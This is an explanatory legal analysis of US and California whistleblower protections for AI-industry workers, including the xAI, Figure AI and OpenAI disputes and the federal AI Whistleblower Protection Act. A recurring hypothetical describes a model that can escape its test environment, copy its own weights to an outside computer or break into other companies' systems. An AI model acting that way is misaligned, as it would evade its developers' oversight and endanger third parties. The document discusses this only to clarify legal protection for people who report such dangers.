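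The decision overturned the verdict and a $1.77 million award for Murray's legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025). His lawyers argued in the *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025) that eight other federal appeals courts use the wording the Second Circuit had rejected. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November (SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026, and the two sides settled in March (Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*, 2026), so the dispute ended after 14 years with no finding in place that UBS retaliated.

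The stricter wording applies in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has used the looser wording in a railway case under the same framework, so an engineer at a listed company may have a slightly easier case in San Francisco than in Manhattan. A federal civil servant has the easiest task because, as the Second Circuit noted, the Whistleblower Protection Act lets her prove a contributing factor just by showing that the official knew of her report and acted within a reasonable time afterwards.

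### *Lawson v. PPG* and the company's burden

California's leading case on proof concerns Wallen Lawson, who is unrelated to the mutual-fund case of the same name. He looked after a paint manufacturer's products in hardware stores. He said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the stores would have to sell it at a discount and the manufacturer could avoid buying it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics line and told the supervisor he refused to do it. The company investigated and stopped the practice, but the supervisor continued to evaluate him. Some months later the company dismissed Lawson for poor performance. He had missed sales targets, and the company had put him on an improvement plan that spring.

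A federal judge ruled against Lawson under *McDonnell Douglas*, a test from discrimination law. It requires the employer only to state a legitimate reason, which the worker must then prove is a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Leondra Kruger explained for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the test does not suit claims under section 1102.5, because courts applying it look for one true reason, whereas an employer may have several. Lawson could have been a poor salesman and still have lost his job partly because he complained.

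Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, the worker must show on the balance of probabilities that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons", not just that it could have. If the engineer missed three deadlines, the company needs evidence that it dismisses people for that, such as its treatment of colleagues who made no report. The ruling left open whether Lawson's employer had retaliated, and his case went back to the trial court for a decision under the new test, according to National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*.

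Kruger also wrote that section 1102.6 still requires proof of retaliatory intent, which probably conflicts with *Murray* less than it seems to. In *Murray*, the US Supreme Court rejected a requirement of animus, but Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that a worker must still show that the employer intended to treat her differently because of her report.

### California's 90-day presumption

Since January 2024, section 98.6 of the California Labor Code has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected activity. Section 98.6 also covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects. This helps explain why dismissed AI workers sue under both.

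A company can rebut the presumption with evidence of a lawful reason, though the section does not specify how strong that evidence must be. The presumption therefore helps a worker most at the start of a case, when they have little evidence besides suspicious timing and the company holds the documents. A company can avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to act, but the worker can still use the timing as ordinary evidence.

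Section 98.6 of the Labor Code does not list the chapter that contains SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk. A safety evaluator who reports a danger that breaks no law therefore probably gets no presumption of retaliation, but one who reports a breach of the company's safety framework does.

### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. The complaint gives only his side. Kim says he complained in December 2024 that xAI was putting too few resources into AI safety, and began warning in about January 2025 that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, dismissed such concerns, saying "AI safety is useless". In August 2025 Kim sent the legal department a report that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups. He updated Elon Musk on the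 work on Friday, 12 September. Ba fired him the following Monday, the week Kim was due to present his findings to the company's leaders.

Kim makes five claims, all under California law: retaliation under sections 1102.5 and 98.6, dismissal in violation of public policy, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith implied in his contract. SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job, and xAI was not publicly traded.

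If his dates are right, the presumption should cover his reports from mid-June 2025 on, but not the earlier ones. He also alleges that Ba first said the safety project was "not working out" and then kept changing the explanation. Juries often treat shifting reasons as a sign that an employer is hiding the real one.

He may find it harder to connect the warnings to a law. He cites a federal ban on teaching people to make weapons, but the part he relies on applies only if the teacher knows the learner intends to commit a violent crime, which is hard to show for a chatbot that answers strangers. He also cites a California statute that condemns discrimination in AI, but it mainly concerns the state government's own use of AI. His claim that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased looks more promising. He needs only reasonable cause to believe that some law was broken, but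 he must persuade a jury that he held that belief at the time.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No formal defence or ruling was publicly known by early December.

### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. He sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)). He said the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull.

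He relies on sections 1102.5 and 98.6 and on public policy. His warnings fit section 1102.5 better than most AI safety concerns do, because they were partly about danger to the company's own staff. According to DigiconAsia, he says he disclosed suspected violations of federal workplace-safety rules. The French law firm DDG describes the short gap between his warnings and his dismissal as central to his case.

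Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. According to KMJournal, Gruendel says the company told him at the time that its business direction had changed. If he can prove the company said that, a jury might conclude that Figure invented the performance problem later. But employers sometimes give a vague reason to soften a dismissal, so his past reviews could matter more. No court is known to have ruled on whether Figure retaliated.

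### The OpenAI executive

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use its products. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Futurism's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI accused her of sexually discriminating against a male employee. She called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

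She is not known to have sued, so there are no legal claims or formal defence to examine. Sayidali and colleagues use her case to argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. That may be too pessimistic about California law. If she showed that a protected report contributed to the decision to dismiss her, OpenAI would have to prove its explanation by clear and convincing evidence. The first step might be the harder one for her. Opposing a product launch is not a protected disclosure unless she also reported a suspected violation, and nothing public shows whether she linked her concerns about children's safety to a particular law.

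An accusation of misconduct is also harder for a worker to answer than a complaint about performance. If OpenAI honestly believed the accusation after a fair investigation, and would have dismissed any executive for the same thing, it would have a defence even if the accusation was wrong.

### Which claims can a company send to arbitration?

Many American employers require new staff to agree that a private arbitrator, not a court, will decide any dispute. Arbitration has no jury, hearings are usually closed, and the grounds for appeal are very narrow. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes most of these agreements enforceable, and it overrides state laws that single them out. California passed a law to stop employers from requiring them, but a federal appeals court blocked it in 2023.

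A company can therefore usually force claims under section 1102.5, SB 53, New York's section 740 and public policy into arbitration. The arbitrator applies the same law and can award the same remedies. California sets conditions on arbitration. For example, an employer that pays the arbitrator's fees late can lose its right to arbitrate, though the state's supreme court has narrowed that rule, according to Hanson Bridgett's *2026 California Labor & Employment Update* (2025).

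Congress has exempted some federal retaliation claims from arbitration agreements signed before the dispute. Sarbanes-Oxley claims are exempt, and the consumer-finance and money-laundering laws have similar rules. Dodd-Frank added the Sarbanes-Oxley exemption but contains none for its own retaliation claim, and two federal appeals courts have sent such claims to arbitration. A third, in *Robertson v. Intratek* (2020), did the same with a claim under section 4712, although that section bars employers from making workers waive their rights.

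If a worker at a listed company sues under both Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5, she may have to fight in two places at once.

Arbitration also hides disputes from other workers. In a lawsuit between xAI and OpenAI, OpenAI (2025) told the court that a former xAI finance employee had filed an arbitration demand in which he said he left because he would not tolerate unlawful activity. The public cannot read the demand, and this description of it comes from xAI's opponent in the case. Without the lawsuit, few people would know the demand existed.

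An arbitration agreement does not bind government agencies that never signed it. A worker who signed one can still complain to California's Labor Commissioner, who can investigate and sue in her own name, as she did for the bartender in *Kolla's*.

### What can a successful worker win?

| Claim | Job back | Lost pay | Punitive damages | Legal fees | Deadline | Can be forced into arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
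| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | Single | No | Yes | 180 days | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Yes | Double | No | Yes | 6 years, or 3 from discovery (10 at most) | Usually |
| Sections 4701 and 4712 | Yes | Single | No | Yes | 3 years | Yes, according to one appeals court |
| False Claims Act | Yes | Double | No | Yes | 3 years | Usually |
| California, section 1102.5 | Possible | Single | Uncertain | Yes | 3 years (1 for the civil penalty) | Yes |
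| California, SB 53's danger rule | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Not stated, probably 3 years | Yes |
| California public-policy claim | Rarely | Single | Yes | Usually not | 2 years | Yes |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Single | If wilful or malicious | Yes | 2 years | Yes |

Sanford Wadler's case shows why lawyers combine these claims. Bio-Rad, a laboratory-equipment company, fired him as general counsel after he told its directors that he suspected bribery in China. In 2017 a jury awarded him $2.96 million in lost pay and $5 million in punitive damages, and Dodd-Frank doubled the lost pay. An appeals court removed the doubling because he had not reported to the SEC, and it also set aside his Sarbanes-Oxley verdict. He kept almost $8 million because the jury had also found that his firing violated public policy.

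Legal fees can decide whether a worker finds a lawyer at all. Murray's came to nearly twice his award.

A worker has a duty to look for similar work, and courts subtract what she earns, or reasonably could have earned, from her lost pay. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, shortly before he sued, so his new salary may reduce what he can recover.

### Does unvested equity count as lost pay?

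Often it does, if the worker can prove that the shares would have vested. Suppose a listed developer pays an engineer $300,000 a year and grants her shares worth $2.4 million that vest evenly over four years. It dismisses her after one year, when $1.8 million has not vested. Six months later she finds a job that pays $250,000 a year plus $200,000 in shares, and she wins her case two years after the dismissal. If share prices have not moved, her losses by then are:

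| | Old job, two years | New job, 18 months | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $600,000 | $375,000 | $225,000 |
| Vested shares | $1,200,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Total | $1,800,000 | $675,000 | $1,125,000 |

Equity accounts for four-fifths of her loss. If a court ignored it, she would recover $225,000 before interest. If Dodd-Frank applied and the court counted the shares as back pay, she would recover $2.25 million. The last $600,000 of her grant would still be outstanding, and she could ask for her job back or for future losses.

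Sarbanes-Oxley entitles a worker who wins to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which is broad enough to include shares. Courts have made such awards under other employment laws. In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), an age-discrimination case, a federal appeals court upheld a multimillion-dollar award for gains that an executive would have made on his stock options. Dodd-Frank and the False Claims Act provide double back pay, but it is less certain that "back pay" in those laws includes equity.

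California's wage laws do not treat unvested shares as earned pay, but damages for an unlawful dismissal can cover what the worker would have earned later. The company can argue that she might have resigned, or that it would have lawfully dismissed her before the shares vested. If the share price tripled after her dismissal, the shares she lost would be worth $3.6 million, and the two sides would argue over whether to use the old price or the new one. A private company's shares may have no market price.

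In his contract claim, Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. The California Supreme Court suggested in *Guz* that an employer might breach its duty of good faith by dismissing a worker to cheat her out of a benefit she was clearly entitled to, such as pay she had already earned. xAI could answer that unvested equity is not yet earned.

### How often do claims succeed?

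Few Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers win a formal ruling. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the Act's first three years in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) and found that employees won 3.6 per cent of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5 per cent of their appeals to administrative law judges. He concluded that officials had read the law too strictly and sometimes misapplied it. Labor Department figures for recent years show that OSHA also upholds only a few per cent of complaints across all the whistleblower laws it handles, while roughly a fifth settle.

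These figures don't show a worker's chance of getting anything, mainly because some cases settle. A company that expects to lose has good reason to pay before OSHA rules, so the strongest cases may never appear among the wins. Filing is also free and needs no lawyer, so many complaints are late, concern an employer the law doesn't cover, or describe no protected report. Some workers with good cases leave OSHA after 180 days and sue in court, and the department doesn't count those results.

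The figures are also a poor guide to claims under California law, which OSHA doesn't handle. No comparable success rate is available for section 1102.5, and arbitration would make one hard to calculate. Too few AI workers have sued for their cases to show a pattern.

### Visas, references and lost years

Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens whose right to stay depends on their job. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after dismissal to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she must wait 180 days after filing a complaint before she can take her case to court. An order giving her the job back two years later may be of little use if she has left the country, and it may not revive an abandoned application for permanent residence.

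The law also gives workers limited help with references. California makes it a crime for a former employer to keep someone out of work by misrepresenting facts about her, and lets her sue for three times her losses. But a company can refuse to say anything beyond her dates of employment, and a recruiter who has read about the dispute may not call her. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so an engineer who loses the trust of two or three of them may have to leave the field.

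A claim can also take years. Murray lost his job in 2012 and did not win at trial until 2017, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal* (2022). The jury awarded him nothing for future earnings.

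## What would the federal bills change?

The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect AI workers in every state, including some who report dangers that aren't illegal. As of early December 2026, neither it nor any other federal AI whistleblower bill is known to have passed.

Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792. The House of Representatives has a companion bill, H.R. 3460, with matching definitions. Twenty-two groups wrote in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They argued that technology workers had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". In July 2026 the Senate bill was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower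 Protection Act*.

### What could a worker report, and to whom?

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports of three things:

- an "AI security vulnerability", which is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI; and
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

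The bill calls the second and third of these "AI violations". A worker needs only a reasonable belief that she is reporting one of the three.

The bill sets no minimum for computing power, revenue or casualties, so it would apply to small start-ups and to many dangers that SB 53 excludes. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulatory or law-enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone else they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. A compliance lawyer, who may not qualify as a recipient under SB 53, usually would under this bill. The list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

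The bill does not cover violations of state law. An engineer in Texas who reported only that her employer had breached SB 53 would therefore need to show that the breach also violated federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a critique by supporters of the bill, recommends that it also cover violations of state AI laws, noting that states are regulating AI faster than Congress is.

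### Would the bill protect the engineer's first warning?

Suppose the San Francisco engineer emails her manager about the escape flaw one evening, and the company fires her the next morning. She has not found a broken law, so she would probably rely on the third category, which concerns a company's failure to respond to a danger. If her managers first learned of the flaw from her email, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond.

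She could reply that the company had known for months that its test environment was weak, if that was true. She might also be able to report the flaw as a security vulnerability, which would not require a danger to the public or a poor response from the company. That would work if the flaw let the model copy its weights to an outside computer, where someone could take them. It probably would not work if the flaw only let the model break into other companies' systems, because nobody would acquire the developer's technology.

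A second warning would be easier to protect. For example, if one of the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring had then written to a member of Congress, she could have described both the danger and the executives' response to it.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the bill's words about failing to respond, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. They argue that a worker would have to show both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, "however cosmetic". They somewhat overstate the burden, since the worker would need only a reasonable belief in both. Still, an engineer may not know what senior managers have done about a danger, and the bill does not define an appropriate response.

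All advanced models carry some risk, and Congress may have included the words to protect complaints about companies that handle that risk badly. However, a worker would still have to show that the danger was substantial and specific, which already excludes general unease about AI.

A company might object that even this standard is too vague for it to know which complaints are protected. The standard's long history in federal law helps clarify it, but the cases mostly concern government employees and leave some uncertainty about software that has not yet harmed anyone. A company can avoid a lawsuit without resolving that uncertainty if it investigates the warning and leaves the worker in her job.

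The bill's reference to national security would also help the engineer if the model could copy a defence supplier's files, even if that threatened nobody's health.

### Complaints, remedies and a possible 90-day trap

The bill follows much the same procedure as Sarbanes-Oxley. A worker complains to the Labor Department first and can go to court if the department has not decided within 180 days. The bill also uses the contributing-factor test. A worker who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including her legal costs.

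The bill would prevent any contract from waiving these rights, and it expressly includes agreements that require arbitration. Section 4712 has only a general ban on waivers, which did not keep the worker's claim in *Robertson v. Intratek* out of arbitration.

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker would have to complain to the Labor Department before she could sue. She may have only 90 days to do so, because the bill adopts the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law, which sets that deadline. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the deadline as at least three years, but the bill's long time limits apply to lawsuits. Sarbanes-Oxley adopts the same aviation procedures but sets its own deadline of 180 days for the first complaint, whereas this bill sets none. A court could therefore decide that an AI worker who waited four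 months had lost her claim. Congress could prevent this by adding a deadline for the first complaint.

### The defence bill amendment

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, tried to add similar protections to the defence authorisation bill. Members of Congress often try to attach other proposals to this bill because Congress passes a version of it every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their proposal, Amendment 6115, among more than 200 amendments that senators submitted on 24 June. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote.

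Sayidali and colleagues call Amendment 6115 "nearly identical" to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but they are mistaken in saying that it goes further by protecting contractors as well as employees. The earlier bill's official congressional text already covers independent contractors. No vote on the amendment is known, and it is unclear whether the final defence bill for fiscal year 2027 contains its terms.

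The Senate passed a narrower bill in May 2026. According to the Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026), S. 4631 would protect whistleblowers, including contractors, when a federal employee orders a reprisal. It would amend section 4701, which currently exempts some reprisals ordered by officials. The change could help an engineer whose company dismissed her at the Pentagon's insistence.

### The Great American AI Act and later bills

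Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included whistleblower protections in a much larger discussion draft from June. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), mostly copies the Senate bill's rule against retaliation. It does not list security vulnerabilities separately, but it also covers the kinds of disclosures that the Whistleblower Protection Act protects for civil servants.

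This addition could solve the problem with the engineer's first warning, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers a substantial and specific danger whether or not anyone has responded to it. If a company argued that the borrowed provisions refer only to federal employees, a court would have good reason to reject that reading, because it would leave the addition with almost no effect in a section about private employers.

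The draft would also impose federal duties on frontier developers, which would give their staff more violations to report. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. Licensed outside organisations would audit large developers. If an auditor decided that a developer's breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have seven days to refer the matter to the US attorney general.

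Congress had three newer proposals by December 2026: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. It is unclear whether any would protect whistleblowers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Workers could speak to these officials on site, but they would still need legal protection for doing so.

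### Could federal law displace California's protections?

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state laws on a subject by saying so in a statute.

Workers would probably keep their rights under state law if the AI Whistleblower Protection Act passed. The Act contains no preemption clause, although it also lacks Sarbanes-Oxley's assurance that those rights remain. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), a laboratory technician at a nuclear-fuel plant said that her employer had punished her for reporting radioactive contamination. The Supreme Court unanimously let her bring a claim under state law, although a federal whistleblower statute also covered her. On that reasoning, an AI worker could use both the federal Act and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code.

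The Great American AI Act is a greater threat to SB 53 because it includes a section titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", which fits SB 53's duties for developers. Section 1102.5 should be much safer because it applies to employers in every industry. SB 53's protection for safety staff who report catastrophic risks is harder to classify because it is an employment rule that California wrote specifically for AI developers.

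Even if section 1102.5 survived, preemption could make it less useful. If Congress displaced the duties in SB 53, a worker could no longer use section 1102.5 to report a breach of that law. She would lose little if Congress replaced those duties with similar federal ones, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, but she would lose much more if Congress blocked state rules without replacing them.

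Congress has twice declined to preempt state AI laws. The Senate kept a ban on them out of a tax and spending bill in July 2025, and negotiators left preemption out of that year's defence bill despite President Trump's support, according to MeriTalk. Whistleblower groups had opposed the second attempt in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), arguing that preemption would eliminate safety standards for AI.

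Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so to block SB 53, the task force would have to persuade a judge that a federal statute or the Constitution overrides it. The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Transformer.

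### Three gaps in the bills

Sayidali and colleagues support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but identify three gaps in it and the similar proposals.

First, the bills help a worker only after she has made a report. The Institute for Law & AI says that anger over OpenAI's exit agreements helped convince lawmakers that a new law was needed. Under the bills, a company could still ask staff to sign such agreements, though it could not enforce them against a protected report. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they cannot be enforced, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. They want a rule like the SEC's, which forbids companies from obstructing reports. The SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which led to an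 $18 million penalty.

An AI version would need an agency to enforce it. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting the Labor Department fine companies up to 1 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that would be up to $200 million.

Second, the bills protect only people whom a company pays. Developers also rely on unpaid academics and other outside testers, and can cut off access to a model for testers who find something inconvenient. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone given access to a non-public system under a written agreement with its developer. They also worry about employees of evaluation organisations, but the bill would give them some protection. It forbids an "employer" to retaliate against a worker for reporting an AI violation, and does not require the violation to be the employer's own. A testing firm therefore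 could not fire an employee for reporting a developer to Congress, although the developer could stop working with the firm.

The table shows how the bill would change the legal position of workers in California who report a serious danger to a federal agency. It covers cases where the company has broken no law but the worker reasonably believes it has responded badly to the danger.

| Worker | Under current California law | Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
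|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator at a frontier developer | Protected if the risk is catastrophic | Protected |
| Product engineer | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Paid freelance red-teamer | Usually not protected | Protected |
| Former employee who reports after leaving | Doubtful | Protected, including from blacklisting |
| Employee of an outside testing firm | Probably not protected | Protected from her own firm only |
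| Unpaid academic tester | Not protected | Not protected |

The third gap is that the bills do not specify whether taking back a worker's shares counts as retaliation, or whether double back pay includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. A remedy based only on salary could exclude about half of such a worker's pay.

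The Senate bill's wording gives workers a reasonable argument on the first of these questions. It forbids discrimination in the terms of employment or "post-employment", which could cover excluding a former employee from a share sale. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that adding one sentence to the bill could spare workers years in court.

Gitau and colleagues also propose helping foreign workers, who may have to leave the country long before a case ends. A worker who credibly showed that retaliation had put her visa at risk would receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, and could renew it while her complaint was pending.

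### Would protected reports leak secrets?

The Senate bill protects only lawful reports to officials and to people inside the company, which limits the risk that sensitive information about an AI model will reach competitors or foreign governments. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill is better than SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of report while protecting employers' legitimate interests. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, said in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that the worst he could say of the bill was that "it doesn't go far enough".

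The bill would leave some risk because it sets no rules on how a congressional office or agency must store what it receives, and a detailed report on how to steal a model's weights would be valuable to a thief. This risk is a reason to require secure channels, but a weak reason to let companies punish whistleblowers, because an unrepaired security flaw can also expose the weights.

Gitau and colleagues would also protect some disclosures to the public. A worker could go public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious. Classified information would remain excluded. The Whistleblower Protection Act already lets civil servants speak to the press, although Gitau and colleagues describe such protection as unprecedented in the United States. Their proposal would carry a greater risk of leaks, since nobody can retrieve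 a technical detail once it is public.

The bill also leaves workers exposed to trade secret claims, because the federal immunity applies only when they report a suspected violation of law. The bill defines a poor response to danger as an "AI violation" but does not make that response illegal. A company could therefore argue that an engineer who sent its test results to an agency had no immunity, and that her disclosure was not the "lawful act" that the bill protects. Congress could prevent this dispute by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

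### Should the government pay AI whistleblowers?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their reports, as the SEC does.

The researchers drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work. They recorded facts in 58 categories, including what had encouraged the person to speak and what had held them back.

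| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Feared retaliation beforehand | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

The figures are ranges because the researchers could not find the answer in some cases. Only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for money does not show that rewards fail.

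Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample has serious limits. It contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show what separates them from colleagues who stayed silent. Famous cases may also involve more retaliation than ordinary ones. And whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble, though the researchers compared several accounts to reduce this bias.

Other research gives more direct support for rewards. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, but only 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Experiments can isolate the effect of money. Wallmeier's (2023) review of them,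 which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards make people more likely to report, though the experiments gave conflicting results on whether payment weakens moral motives.

Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) studied 26 people who had reported drug companies in lawsuits that could earn them a reward. Beri and Baker report that the whistleblowers' main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half had stress-related health problems. People who could receive large sums may understate how much the money mattered to them, but the health problems suggest that even a generous reward has to compensate for a great deal of harm.

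A common objection is that rewards attract false or useless reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 people. These figures do not give a success rate, because many of the awards were for tips from earlier years, but they show how much sorting the agency has to do. Beri and Baker reply that useless tips do little harm if officials can reject them reliably. They add that a reward must be smaller than the penalty, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation, collect the reward and share the profit.

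A more basic limitation is that a whistleblower rewarded with a share of the penalty would get nothing when an AI danger breaks no law. Even for a breach of SB 53, the reward would be fairly small, since 30 per cent of the maximum penalty for one violation is $300,000, or about half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer.

Rewards suit export controls better, since smuggling AI chips is clearly illegal and hard for outsiders to detect. On 20 May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower reward programme for export violations and protect people who report them, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026). An employee could use it to report illegal chip sales, but probably not to report a model that escapes its test environment.

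### An office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker also propose a central office to receive and investigate reports about AI. It would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, protect the information from hackers, and advise people unsure whether they had reasonable cause for concern. This advice could help an engineer who understands a model's behaviour but not the legal meaning of "substantial and specific". The office would need far more staff than the SEC's programme, where critics say 30 to 50 people handle tens of thousands of tips a year.

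The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let workers report dangers to the "appropriate regulatory official," but it does not identify that official, create an office to handle the reports, or require anyone to investigate them. The Labor Department would decide only whether the company had retaliated. An engineer fired for warning about a model could therefore win her job back while the model stayed in use.
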